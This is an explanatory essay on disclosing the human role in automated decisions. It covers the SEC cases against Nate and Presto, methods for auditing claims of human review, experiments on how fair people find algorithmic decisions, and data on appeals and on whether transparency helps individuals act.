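Nate was a shopping app that offered to complete purchases on any retailer's website. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that it did this using AI, without human intervention. He raised over $42 million, according to the *Complaint* (2025) filed by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC alleges that contractors, mainly in the Philippines, placed the orders by hand. From the autumn of 2021, simple bots processed some of the orders.

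Presto Automation sold a voice system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants, and stated in five filings that the product eliminated human order taking. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), however, software in the first version of Presto's own technology turned the customer's speech into text, and a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order.

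| Company and date | What it told investors | What the SEC alleges or found |
|---|---|---|
| Nate, February 2020 | 93% to 97% of purchases succeeded automatically, and over 99% among its target audiences | People completed virtually all orders. |
| Nate, spring 2021 | Neural networks carried out purchases as consumers do | In June an employee put the automation rate at "essentially zero". |
| Presto, January 2023 | Over 95% of orders needed no intervention | With Presto's own technology, people entered every order. |

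A more advanced version of Presto's system, which it began testing in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

Presto's claim that 95% of orders were taken without human intervention counted only intervention by restaurant staff and left out the company's own workers abroad. A restaurant manager deciding how many people to schedule could reasonably want that figure, but investors took it to mean that people were hardly involved. In December 2023 Presto disclosed that even by this measure the average for its own technology was 85%.

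When an investor asked how often Nate needed a human to get involved, Saniger gave a figure that excluded problems such as declined credit cards and assumed a user base that "fairly represents the entire world". A percentage like this is hard to interpret without knowing which cases it covers and whether they actually happened.

The Presto case ended in January 2025, when the company agreed to an order to stop violating securities law, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC imposed no fine and took the company's financial condition into account. A week earlier, Presto (2025) had announced the sale of its assets to a group of investors, who planned to continue the business as a private company, Presto Phoenix.

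The allegations in the Nate case have not been proved. Prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025, alongside the SEC's civil lawsuit. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that he pleaded not guilty that December and was released on a $250,000 bond. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind to head towards trial instead of a settlement. As of June 2026, pretrial motions were due in September and the court had scheduled a status conference for 5 November.

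Both cases are about losses to investors. Nate's customers may also have had reason to want to know, since the contractors who placed their orders presumably handled their addresses and payment details. A drive-through customer probably cares less about who enters the order. Hidden workers matter more when they help decide something about a person, as they did in the recruitment tool that Brännström and colleagues studied. A candidate who believes a model scored the interview wouldn't think to ask whether the assessor was tired or prejudiced.

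### Why organisations withhold or shade the facts

In economics, a principal relies on an agent to act on their behalf, but the agent has its own interests and knows more about what it is doing. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) uses this idea to explain secrecy, treating the public as the principal and the organisations that design and use decision systems as its agents. The city is supposed to pay rent support to everyone who qualifies, but it may also want to save money and avoid embarrassment. Secrecy makes it harder for anyone to notice when it puts these aims first.

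Organisations usually justify secrecy on other grounds, such as the risk of gaming, where people use what they learn to get results they don't deserve. If the city announced that no officer checks claims below $300 a month, it would probably receive some false claims for $290. But Cofone and Strandburg do not count it as gaming when people use information to become eligible or to avoid an unjustified refusal, so by their definition the cleaner who learns to send payslips isn't gaming the system.

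A second reason is trade secrecy. This can justify withholding the details of a model that a vendor may have spent years building and that competitors would like to copy, but it is hard to see how a competitor could exploit the number of minutes an officer spends on a file. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* contains an extreme example. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard showing Nate's automation rate and told employees the data was a trade secret, when the rate was effectively zero.

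Reviewers' safety is also a good reason for some secrecy. Someone who has lost their home or custody of a child might threaten the person who approved the decision. The city can protect its officer by withholding their name, since an applicant mainly needs to know what the officer saw and could change. A small office might also need to use a shared address for all contact.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that regulators shouldn't accept without scrutiny claims that disclosure would enable gaming or reveal trade secrets. They would first look at what they call an error profile, which shows how often a system makes each kind of mistake and how the mistakes are distributed across groups. Organisations can usually publish this without helping cheats or competitors. If the profile is very lopsided, regulators should presume further disclosure is necessary unless the organisation can justify the pattern.

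The rent office would fail this test. Its software wrongly refuses 100 people and, in the earlier example, never wrongly grants a claim. One would expect this from a city that set its cut-off to save money. The city might have an innocent explanation, for instance that it can't recover wrong payments but can correct wrong refusals on appeal. It would then have to show that people do appeal.

This proposal's weak point is that the city also produces the error figures. A city willing to distort its account of the officer's role might distort those too, so someone else would need to check a sample of files. Cofone and Strandburg also want to tailor disclosure to its audience. The city could give applicants a short explanation, publish the error rates, and show an auditor the vendor's confidential material.

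Misleading statements can result from weak internal checks as well as from strategy. The SEC found that Presto had no established process for drafting or checking its reports to investors, and that nobody was formally responsible for their accuracy. Several executives objected internally, and one warned in January 2023 that the company was advertising high accuracy "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". The company corrected its statements only after it learned of the SEC's investigation.

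### How to check a claim

Different claims leave different traces, and an organisation can defeat most of the simple checks.

| Claim | What could contradict it | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| "An officer reviews every refusal." | A log of which documents the officer opened, and when | An officer can open a document without reading it. |
| "Officers use their own judgment." | Override data, compared across different kinds of files | Officers may reverse a few refusals at random to look independent. |
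| "Our system needs almost no human help." | Contractors' invoices and raw records of each case | The company may define "help" narrowly. |
| "The system works as we demonstrated." | Test cases that the company can't recognise | The company may identify the testers and treat them better. |

Logs are most useful when they record more than the officer's final decision, such as which records the officer opened. An officer who approved a refusal without opening the tax record can't have compared it with the form. The log should also show whether the officer acted before or after the letter went out.

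An outsider can easily check a claim about time per case by dividing the total time spent by the number of cases. If a city claims that an officer spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 refusals, but timesheets show 60 hours for this work, the average can't be more than 3.6 minutes. This check can reveal impossible claims but can't show that the officer used the time well.

An auditor can learn little from an override rate alone, as the example of the 100 wrong refusals showed, but comparing rates between groups can help. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 refused applicants attached payslips, which the software can't read. An officer who reads the files would probably reverse more of those refusals than of the others. If the officer reverses 5% of refusals in both groups, the auditor should check whether the officer opened the payslips.

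Auditors need direct access to records and people. At Nate, most employees reportedly didn't know the state of the technology, so many of them could have answered an investor's questions honestly without revealing it. Records of payments to hundreds of contractors would have been harder to explain. At a benefits office, an auditor could privately ask reviewers what happens when they disagree with the software.

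Test purchases work only if they look like ordinary orders. Before one investor put money into Nate, an employee of the investor bought something through it, and the purchase seemed to work. According to the SEC, Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that staff could complete those orders promptly. It would have been better to place many orders at once from unfamiliar email addresses and time each one. Saniger had told an investor that orders took 10 seconds on average, but the SEC alleges that manual processing took substantially longer.

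An outsider could test a claim about human review with the same kind of planted errors that the city could use internally. With the city's consent, an ombudsman could submit ten realistic but fictitious applications, each with a double payment and a payslip that explains it. If an officer catches 30% of such errors, as the city claims, the chance of missing all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Ten misses would be good evidence that the review is worse than claimed. With only five applications, the chance of missing them all would be about 17%, so five misses would be weak evidence.

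The cleaner can't run tests like these, but could ask the city when somebody last opened their file, how long it was open, and which documents that person looked at. A city that keeps proper logs should be able to answer within minutes without naming the officer.

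## How people judge a decision when told who or what made it

The cleaner may find the refusal more or less fair after learning who opened the file. Researchers have studied such reactions in dozens of experiments, usually by describing a decision to several groups and changing only who or what made it.

### Human, algorithm or both

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 early studies, 23 of them from the United States. Fourteen compared human with algorithmic decisions, and their results conflict. In one survey, 54% of respondents expected AI to decide more fairly and 33% expected a human to. Participants in several studies of hiring and criminal justice preferred humans, mainly because they thought algorithms ignore context. Other studies found no difference.

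Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the task. In a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, people judged algorithms to be as fair as humans for mechanical work but less fair for work that needs human judgment. Another study found that people preferred algorithms for simple decisions and humans for complex ones. Rent support involves both kinds of decision. An applicant with steady wages might reasonably prefer software that does the sums the same way for everyone, while the cleaner needs someone who can understand why a payment was late.

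Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested whether people judge an algorithm's decision as fairer when humans are also involved. Their participants, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, read about a new algorithm for awarding a qualification that gives workers access to better-paid tasks. Some read that the algorithm made the final decision, and others that staff considered each case after the algorithm. The researchers told each worker that they had passed or failed, but picked the result at random and explained this afterwards. The 579 workers rated the mixed process only 0.09 points fairer on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval about −0.13 to 0.31).

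In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), 267 people read about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected. In some versions, a bank employee oversaw the cases where the algorithm was unsure. The oversight made no measurable difference to how fair the process seemed, and the data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. In an exploratory analysis, participants thought the process slightly less consistent and more biased when a human took part.

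In more recent experiments, participants rated decisions more favourably when a human was involved. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) told 223 people about a city's search for illegal holiday rentals. In one version, software sent the warning letters by itself. In the other, a civil servant evaluated the software's output and decided whether to send a letter. Participants thought the civil servant with software was much more able than software alone. They also thought the civil servant was more benevolent, but the average rating was still negative, at −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.68 for software alone. People who saw the decision-maker as able and honest also tended to find the process fair.

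Yurrita, Verma and colleagues point out that in the two studies that found no effect, the human supervised the algorithm, whereas in their own study the software advised a human who made the decision. The rent office could accurately describe its approving officer's ten minutes of work as "an officer oversees our software" or "an officer decides with the help of software", but the second may well sound fairer.

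Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, gave each of 777 people in the United States one of four scenarios and asked how acceptable human and automated decisions would be. The table shows how many found each kind of decision at least somewhat acceptable.

| Scenario | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% |
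| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Medical insurance | 49% | 48% |

The preference for humans was significant in every scenario except insurance. Even for prison sentences, fewer than half of participants found the human decision acceptable, so adding a person doesn't guarantee approval.

The largest of the recent studies is Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026). They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which in each pair they would rather face. Each system had a random mix of features, including who decided and how often it rejected qualified applicants. Involving a human raised a system's chance of being chosen by about 27 percentage points, roughly as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

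Participants in these last two studies may have shown a stronger preference partly because they could compare options, which makes the difference between a human and an algorithm hard to miss. In a study that Yurrita, Verma and colleagues discuss, people preferred a human with software to a human alone for complex decisions, but only if they saw both options. Experiments that show each person a single arrangement are closer to the situation of the cleaner, who gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with. The chance to compare can't explain all of the conflicting results, though, because the holiday-rental experiment also showed each person only one version.

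### Whether the outcome was favourable

The result often matters more than who decided. Failing lowered the Mechanical Turk workers' fairness ratings by 1.04 points (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.26), even though the researchers assigned results at random. Some workers also saw figures showing that the algorithm made errors for 10.7% of women and 2.6% of men, with similar gaps by age and race. Seeing these figures lowered ratings by only 0.41 points compared with seeing nearly equal error rates.

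*Artificial fairness?*, an experiment on police decisions with over 600 participants, also found that the outcome clearly affected how people judged a decision. It found no overall difference in how they judged decisions that involved an algorithm and those that did not.

People may sometimes prefer to get bad news from a machine. *For Me or Against Me?* reports six experiments in which people judged favourable decisions fairer than unfavourable ones whoever made them, but judged unfavourable decisions fairer when they came from AI than from a person. They seemed to think of AI as unemotional, and the difference shrank when the researchers drew attention to AI's biases. The Mechanical Turk study provides weak evidence of the same pattern. The effect of adding staff was 0.42 points lower among workers who failed than among those who passed, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

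The cleaner might therefore be more upset to learn that an officer had approved the refusal. That would be reasonable if the officer could have asked about the March earnings and didn't.

Because outcomes influence people's ratings, satisfaction surveys are also a poor check on human review. Suppose successful applicants to the rent office rate its fairness at 5 out of 7 and refused applicants rate it at 4. The software refuses 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, and the officer reverses 50 of those refusals. The average rating is then 4.905. Without the officer it would be 4.900, a drop too small for a survey to detect. The city would learn more by surveying refused applicants separately, and even more by rechecking their files.

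### Whether someone could change the decision

In a 2019 experiment described by Starke and colleagues, Lee and several colleagues let people adjust how an algorithm divided resources. Participants found the algorithm fairer when they had this control over the outcome. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2018 that people were far more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. This was true even when the adjustments allowed were too small to noticeably improve the forecasts.

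Participants in both experiments had control themselves, like the officer but unlike the cleaner. An officer who could raise or lower scores by up to two points might like the software more, but the cleaner's score of 24 would rise to at most 26, and the cleaner would still be refused.

For an affected person, the nearest equivalent is an appeal. In the experiment about Kim's loan, some participants read that Kim could not challenge the rejection. Others read that Kim could send objections and new information to whoever or whatever had made the original decision. The rest read that Kim could ask a different person to decide again using the original information.

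Both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem clearly fairer, and the difference between them was not significant. For the cleaner they would be very different, because only the first lets the officer see payslips. The ratings therefore show that people value having an appeal, but not that they can tell which kind would help. Participants still doubted that Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated it −1.84 on average without an appeal and −0.81 when Kim could send new information.

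The job seekers' choices allow a comparison between an appeal and other features:

| Change to the hiring system | Rise in its chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
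| A human looks again after a rejection, on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

In the first two rows, job seekers valued having AI screen applicants first only three points less than an arrangement where a human could look at everybody. This is surprisingly close, because no human sees the people the AI rejects. They are in the same position as the applicant ranked 212th, whose file the recruiters never open. Job seekers may have expected to pass the screening, or may not have thought about what it would mean for those who don't. An employer could truthfully advertise that "a human makes the final decision" and get most of the approval that a fuller review would bring.

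### Whether people had seen the system make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey documented algorithm aversion in 2015. People who have seen an algorithm err tend to abandon it even when it predicts better than a human, so this reaction is a poor guide to whether to trust the algorithm or the human.

The job seekers saw only a stated error rate, not actual mistakes, but their choices are a useful test of why people value appeals. Suppose an appeal corrects half of all wrongful rejections. If a system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, rejections affecting 5% of all qualified applicants would be reversed on appeal. If it wrongly rejects 30%, that figure rises to 15%. An applicant who cares only about correcting errors should value the appeal about three times as much in the second case.

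The job seekers valued human involvement about equally in both cases. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt could rule out a change of more than three percentage points in either direction. Its value didn't rise with the error rate either. It was 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt suggest that applicants may value an appeal partly as a sign of respect. Applicants could also suspect that a company with such a bad system would run bad appeals, which would cancel out the greater need for one. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because participants learned only that an appeal was available, not how well it worked.

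Outside an experiment, it is hard to separate a bad outcome from a visible mistake. The cleaner has experienced both. Someone refused because of another person's wages, whose letter doesn't mention those wages, has experienced only the bad outcome and may never learn of the mistake.

### What people ask to know

Australian research by the OAIC found that 89% of respondents supported a right to know about automated decisions and 86% wanted the government to report publicly on any technology it uses to inform decisions. These figures don't show which facts people want to know.

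For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people who knew little about AI, including job seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. Each considered either a program that predicts a job seeker's chances of finding work or a health wristband for older people. Participants had 30 minutes to ask an interviewer their own questions about the technology before voting on whether to adopt it.

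Participants asked roughly 390 questions. Almost half were about the system itself, such as which facts about a person it considered and what mistakes it made. Many of the technical questions came up only after the interviewer handed out a list of sample questions from AI practitioners halfway through the session, but participants had already begun asking about errors and limitations on their own.

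Many other questions were about the people and organisations around the system. Eighteen were about why anyone wanted to introduce it. Fourteen were about its effect on relations between people, nearly all about the employment program. One counsellor wanted to be sure that conversations with job seekers would still be possible. Another participant asked how to get errors corrected, and a job seeker asked, "Is there such a thing as a right of appeal?" People who thought a system was risky tended to ask about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked.

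After receiving the answers, four participants reported better understanding and six reported worse, although nine became more confident in their vote. Lower self-reported understanding can be a sign of learning, as when one job seeker concluded, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." A city that judged its letters by whether applicants felt they understood them could therefore favor a letter that left out the difficult parts.

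Yurrita and several coauthors interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and asked them about challenging automated decisions. The interviewees asked for help making sense of a decision, support in contesting it and clarity about who was responsible.

Participants in Bosri and colleagues' study, explaining their ratings in their own words, valued people who could recognise "grey areas", such as a mortgage applicant with little credit history. But they also worried that staff might be prejudiced, in a bad mood or under pressure to meet quotas. A letter stating that an officer made the decision would reassure recipients about grey areas but not about these worries. The city could address both by describing what the officer can take into account and how many files they have to finish in a day.

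### Whether disclosure lowers trust

An organisation may lose people's trust by disclosing that it uses AI. In 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported in 2025, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. According to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026), Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a loss of perceived legitimacy, the sense that someone is acting properly. *LLM or Human?* (2026) adds that the drop was smaller among people with positive views of AI.

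Most later studies have found similar penalties, for example in news. In a 2025 advertising study, however, disclosure had both positive and negative effects. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which disclosing AI's part in writing research abstracts increased trustworthiness. Disclosure removed the uncertainty that led other readers to speculate about where the text came from.

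These findings may be compatible. Disclosing AI use is unwelcome to readers who assume that a person did the work, but an honest statement can end the guessing for those who already suspect AI. Suspicion is probably becoming more common as more people use AI, so older experiments may overstate how negatively readers react to disclosure today.

The wording of a disclosure could also affect trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) discusses experiments in which people distrusted headlines with an AI label, apparently because they took the label to mean that no human had supervised the work. In another study, readers trusted articles less when they were labelled as AI-generated, although they rated them as accurate and fair, and listing the articles' sources reduced the effect. This suggests that accurately describing the human role might reduce trust less than a bare label does, though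 it might reduce trust more if, for example, an officer spends one minute on each file.

Most of this research concerns writing and other creative work, so it doesn't show how much trust a benefits office would lose.

Losing trust isn't always bad. Claimants in Michigan would have been right to distrust MiDAS's fraud findings. Starke and colleagues describe a study in which explanations made an algorithm seem fairer when they showed an equal distribution and less fair when they showed an uneven one. If the city disclosed that its officer misses 70 of every 100 wrong refusals and its fairness ratings didn't fall, that would suggest applicants hadn't read or understood the figure.

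### Nominal review and fairness ratings

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt cite 1990 research by Allan Lind and colleagues, who found that people judged a process fairer when they could state their views, even when it was too late to change the outcome. The cleaner might similarly feel better after a polite hearing with an officer who has no power to reverse the refusal.

This creates a problem for an organisation that uses fairness ratings to choose its wording. Suppose the city tests two descriptions of the same one-minute check. "An officer reviewed your application" gets an average rating of 4.6, and "an officer spent about one minute on your application" gets 3.9. The city would choose the first, although the second gives people a much better idea of what happened. It could therefore raise its rating by changing the wording, without paying to improve the review.

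Hypothetical choices also leave out the time and effort a procedure takes. The job seekers could choose a system with an appeal without waiting for a result or gathering documents. Many might value the appeal less if it took three months. Kim's loan was even further from a real decision, since participants judged what happened to an imaginary person. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues also told their story in the third person, so that participants' own wins and losses would not affect their ratings. This makes it easier to isolate the human's role but removes one of the strongest influences on people who receive real decisions.

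People may also use a system without accepting it. On average, the job seekers rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24 out of 5, but the legitimacy of using AI this way at 2.85. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway. People who need help with rent have even less choice, so a city can't treat 10,000 applications as evidence that applicants approve of its software.

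The city could run a more informative test by giving refused applicants accurate descriptions of two reviews. In one, the officer has ten minutes, can ask for payslips and catches 70% of wrong refusals. In the other, the officer has one minute, sees only the score and catches 10%. If applicants rate the two as about equally fair, the descriptions aren't helping them tell a useful review from a nominal one.

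## Whether disclosure helps people act

An applicant who can tell a useful human review from a nominal one may still be unable to do anything about a refusal. Disclosing the human role helps only if the information arrives in time and shows who can change the outcome. The applicant must also be able to choose a response, and that response must have an effect.

### From a letter to a changed decision

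| Step | What must hold | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The notice arrives in time | The cleaner reads it while the city still accepts challenges. | Michigan sent fraud questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking. |
| It shows who can change the outcome | It describes what that person can look at and what they can change. | "You may write back" could lead to an officer or to a clerk who only types in figures. |
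| The person can choose a response | The cleaner has the evidence, time and help to use at least one option. | The employer takes six weeks to supply payslips, and the deadline is 30 days. |
| The response has an effect | Someone with the power to reverse the refusal considers it properly. | The officer who approved the refusal spends one minute confirming it. |

A weak step limits the effect of improving the others. Suppose the city wrongly refuses 100 people, and 90% of them read the letter in time. Half of those readers realise that an officer can reverse the refusal, half of that group send useful evidence, and the officer reverses 80% of their refusals. The city corrects 18 of the 100 errors. If a clearer letter raised the share of readers who know about the officer from 50% to 90%, the city would correct about 32. But if the officer reversed only 10% of these refusals, the clearer letter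 would raise corrections from about two to about four.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets out what makes the review of a decision credible. People need a plain-language notice of their rights, an easy way to file a challenge and a defined timeline. Reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, and the organisation shouldn't be able to choose which cases they hear. The rent office's letter gives the cleaner 30 days to write back but sets no deadline for the city's answer. The missing deadline matters to people in the cleaner's position. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

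### Which letter to write

The cleaner's best response depends on what the human did. If software decided alone, the cleaner should look for a figure to correct. That is easy for someone whose record contains another person's wages. But the cleaner's record is accurate, so the letter would have to enclose both payslips and ask the clerk to enter February's wages under February. If the program ignores the form whenever it conflicts with the tax record, this won't work, and the cleaner should go to the ombudsman without waiting for a second refusal.

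An officer with discretion can consider facts that the form has no box for, so in this case the cleaner should explain why the wages came late. A note from the employer might help more than a corrected figure.

In the office where an officer only approved the refusal, the same explanation might go back to that officer. The cleaner should ask for a different reviewer, who would ideally look at the payslips before reading the earlier decision. If the office has only one officer, the cleaner would have to ask for a manager or go to the ombudsman.

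Without this information, the cleaner could still send one letter with corrected figures, an explanation and a request for a new reviewer. An advice charity might well recommend this, and the option makes disclosure somewhat less valuable. But the cleaner would have to know that all these options existed, and would still not know whether to write to the city at all. If nobody there can do more than type in figures, the cleaner could lose several weeks waiting for a review that nobody there can carry out.

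### Changing the next decision or revoking the last one

An explanation of the score would help the cleaner choose what to send, but explanations can serve different purposes. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestability, which aims to undo a past one. To contest a decision, a person needs enough information to demand that the organisation revoke it. The cleaner could get recourse by applying again once the tax record shows normal wages, but that wouldn't pay the rent for the months in between. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected contestability by comparison, mainly because it lacks a clear formal definition.

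Huang and Grote examine counterfactual explanations, which describe how a different input would have changed the output. A program often generates them by searching for the smallest change that reverses the result. The cleaner might be told, "You would have qualified if your rent were $60 higher", which could be true without hinting at the double payment. Huang and Grote conclude that such explanations are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation.

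They suggest letting people test a limited number of changes they choose themselves. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a similar right, so that people can gather evidence for an appeal without hiring a lawyer or seeing the inside of the model. The cleaner could enter one month's wages for March instead of two. If the score rose from 24 to 52, a printout would show an officer what had gone wrong.

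A test like this shows how the software behaves, but not how the officer used its score. If the officer had refused the claim because of a missing tenancy agreement, a score of 52 wouldn't help. When a person makes the final decision, the cleaner also needs to know how much that person relied on the score and what else they considered.

### How often people challenge decisions

American health insurance provides some of the best data on how often people use a right to appeal. Private companies run Medicare Advantage plans, mainly for people over 65, and often require approval before they pay for care. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that insurers denied 4.1 million of these requests in full or in part in 2024 (*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up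 from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

These figures cover denials made by both people and programs, so they can't show how people respond to automated denials in particular. A reversal also doesn't prove that the insurer made a mistake, because the original request may have lacked a document. The cleaner's application had no payslips attached, so a reversal in that case might not prove a mistake either.

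Still, people did not appeal about 3.6 million denials. These were probably weaker cases on average. But if even 11% of them would have succeeded on appeal, people missed more reversals by not appealing than the roughly 380,000 they won.

More recent figures, for 2025, come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which covers the largest insurers. Its appeal figures are for non-urgent requests only:

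| Type of insurance | Share of appealed denials that insurers reversed |
|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, for people on low incomes | 47% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplace plans | 43% |

The drop from 80.7% to 67% for Medicare Advantage may not be a real change, since the two sets of figures cover different insurers and requests. The newer data also don't show how many people appealed.

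The difference between the three types of insurance may exist partly because only Medicare Advantage automatically sends a case to an independent reviewer when the insurer upholds its own denial. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that automatic review gives insurers a reason to look more closely at the first appeal. If that is right, the rent office could improve its appeals by sending every unsuccessful one to an ombudsman.

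Medicare Advantage insurers have to explain in their denial notices how to appeal, so most people who didn't appeal had presumably been told how. Some will have accepted the decision, while others may have been too ill or found the process too difficult. The share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals, and the insurers' patients differ, but the range suggests that a legal right to appeal doesn't by itself determine how many people use it.

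Data on requests for human review of automated decisions are scarce, partly because the GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish them. YouTube's data on copyright disputes are a rough substitute. Its Content ID system compares uploaded videos with copyright owners' material, and uploaders can dispute the resulting claims. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, uploaders disputed 0.54% of automated claims and 1.13% of manual ones. Over 65% of disputes ended in the uploader's favour.

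TorrentFreak reads the difference as a sign that human involvement triggers more complaints. But people may make manual claims in harder cases, where mistakes are more likely. Many uploaders may also have ignored wrong claims because little was at stake.

Even the 65% is hard to interpret, because these disputes typically ended when the copyright owner dropped the claim or didn't reply in time. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the owner has 30 days to decide whether to uphold its own claim. An uploader who expected a neutral YouTube employee to read the dispute would write it for that employee instead of the owner.

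### Whether people have a claim to this knowledge

The city may owe people knowledge of the human role whether or not they use it, so low appeal rates don't settle whether the city should disclose it. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) bases such a claim on autonomy, the ability to shape one's life according to one's own goals.

Vaassen imagines GOV-1, a program that selects candidates for all government jobs. It is reliable and fair, people trust it, and rejected applicants can ask another system to consider their applications. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether to take an extra mathematics course or keep a role in the student union. GOV-1 therefore makes it harder for the student to plan a life, even if it never makes a mistake.

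Vaassen argues that applicants need to know which changes would alter the result, not the inner details of the program or brain that produced it. A hiring committee that hid its criteria would harm applicants in the same way as a program that did. The argument therefore avoids some philosophers' objection that demands for transparency hold software to a higher standard than people, since nobody expects a committee to explain how its members' brains work.

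GOV-1 is about what to put in an application, but its argument seems to extend to the human role. What the cleaner can achieve by explaining the late wages depends on whether anyone will read the explanation. If the city admitted that no officer would look at the file, that would still help, because the cleaner could go straight to the ombudsman or start looking for a cheaper room.

A misleading disclosure may be worse than none. Vaassen quotes the philosopher John Christman, who argues that people aren't autonomous when they act on a false belief a manipulator gave them, if they would object to forming beliefs that way. An applicant is in a similar position if they give up because they were told "an officer carefully reviewed your file" when the officer spent one minute on it.

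The autonomy argument is strongest for decisions that can change someone's life, such as ending their help with the rent. It supports disclosing information only if people can use it. Vaassen gives the example of an explanation that lists the active nodes in a network, which may be accurate but wouldn't help a job applicant. Similarly, the name of the city's software vendor wouldn't help the cleaner write a better appeal, though it could matter a great deal to a journalist.

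### The work that disclosure leaves to individuals

Disclosure can also create work for the people who receive it. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to an explanation creates the illusion of a remedy. They think most people lack the time, money and expertise to use such a right. People who want an explanation may also have unusual cases, like the cleaner who received two months' wages in one month, and simplified explanations describe these cases least accurately.

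Appealing can take people much more work than it would take the organisation to check its own decisions. In the earlier example, the city wrongly refused 180 people over three years after double payments. If each of them spent five hours finding payslips and writing an appeal, that would take 900 hours in total, while an officer could recheck all 240 refusals that followed a double payment in 40 hours. Huang and Grote similarly note that a person contesting a decision has to find the error, whereas developers and deciding organisations have to show that the system as a whole is reliable. The city should still do its own checks even though people have a right to appeal.

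In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) question the assumption that people who can see into a system can govern it. They list ten limitations of transparency, including that it can be disconnected from power. Disclosure that changes nothing may only make people more cynical. If the city told the cleaner that its officer had never reversed a refusal, the cleaner would understand the arrangement but still have no money for the rent.

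Although this is a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone, it is a weak argument for withholding it. The cleaner could take the city's admission to an ombudsman or a court, which would find it harder to dismiss than a suspicion.

Smith (2025) argues in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* that transparency treats the problem as a lack of information and may leave a bad system in place. In Smith's example of a refused benefits application, an explanation may satisfy a formal duty without revealing where the data came from, what the vendor stood to gain or whether the system is biased. It can also be hard to find anyone responsible for a system shaped by several companies and public bodies.

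Smith is right that a good letter to one applicant can leave the system unchanged. The cleaner could win an appeal with two payslips, and the software would make the same mistake the next time an employer paid late. Smith doesn't reject transparency, but wants public monitoring and a role for citizens in introducing these systems. A published count of the wrong refusals the officer misses would at least cover the whole system, though someone would have to act on it.

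### Groups that can use what individuals cannot

*Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) argues that transparency leads to accountability only if there is a critical audience. Unions, journalists, charities and regulators can be that audience, because they can compare cases and spend months on a question. In Uber's case, 171 drivers complained through a human rights group. A single driver would have found it hard to show that the suspensions followed a pattern.

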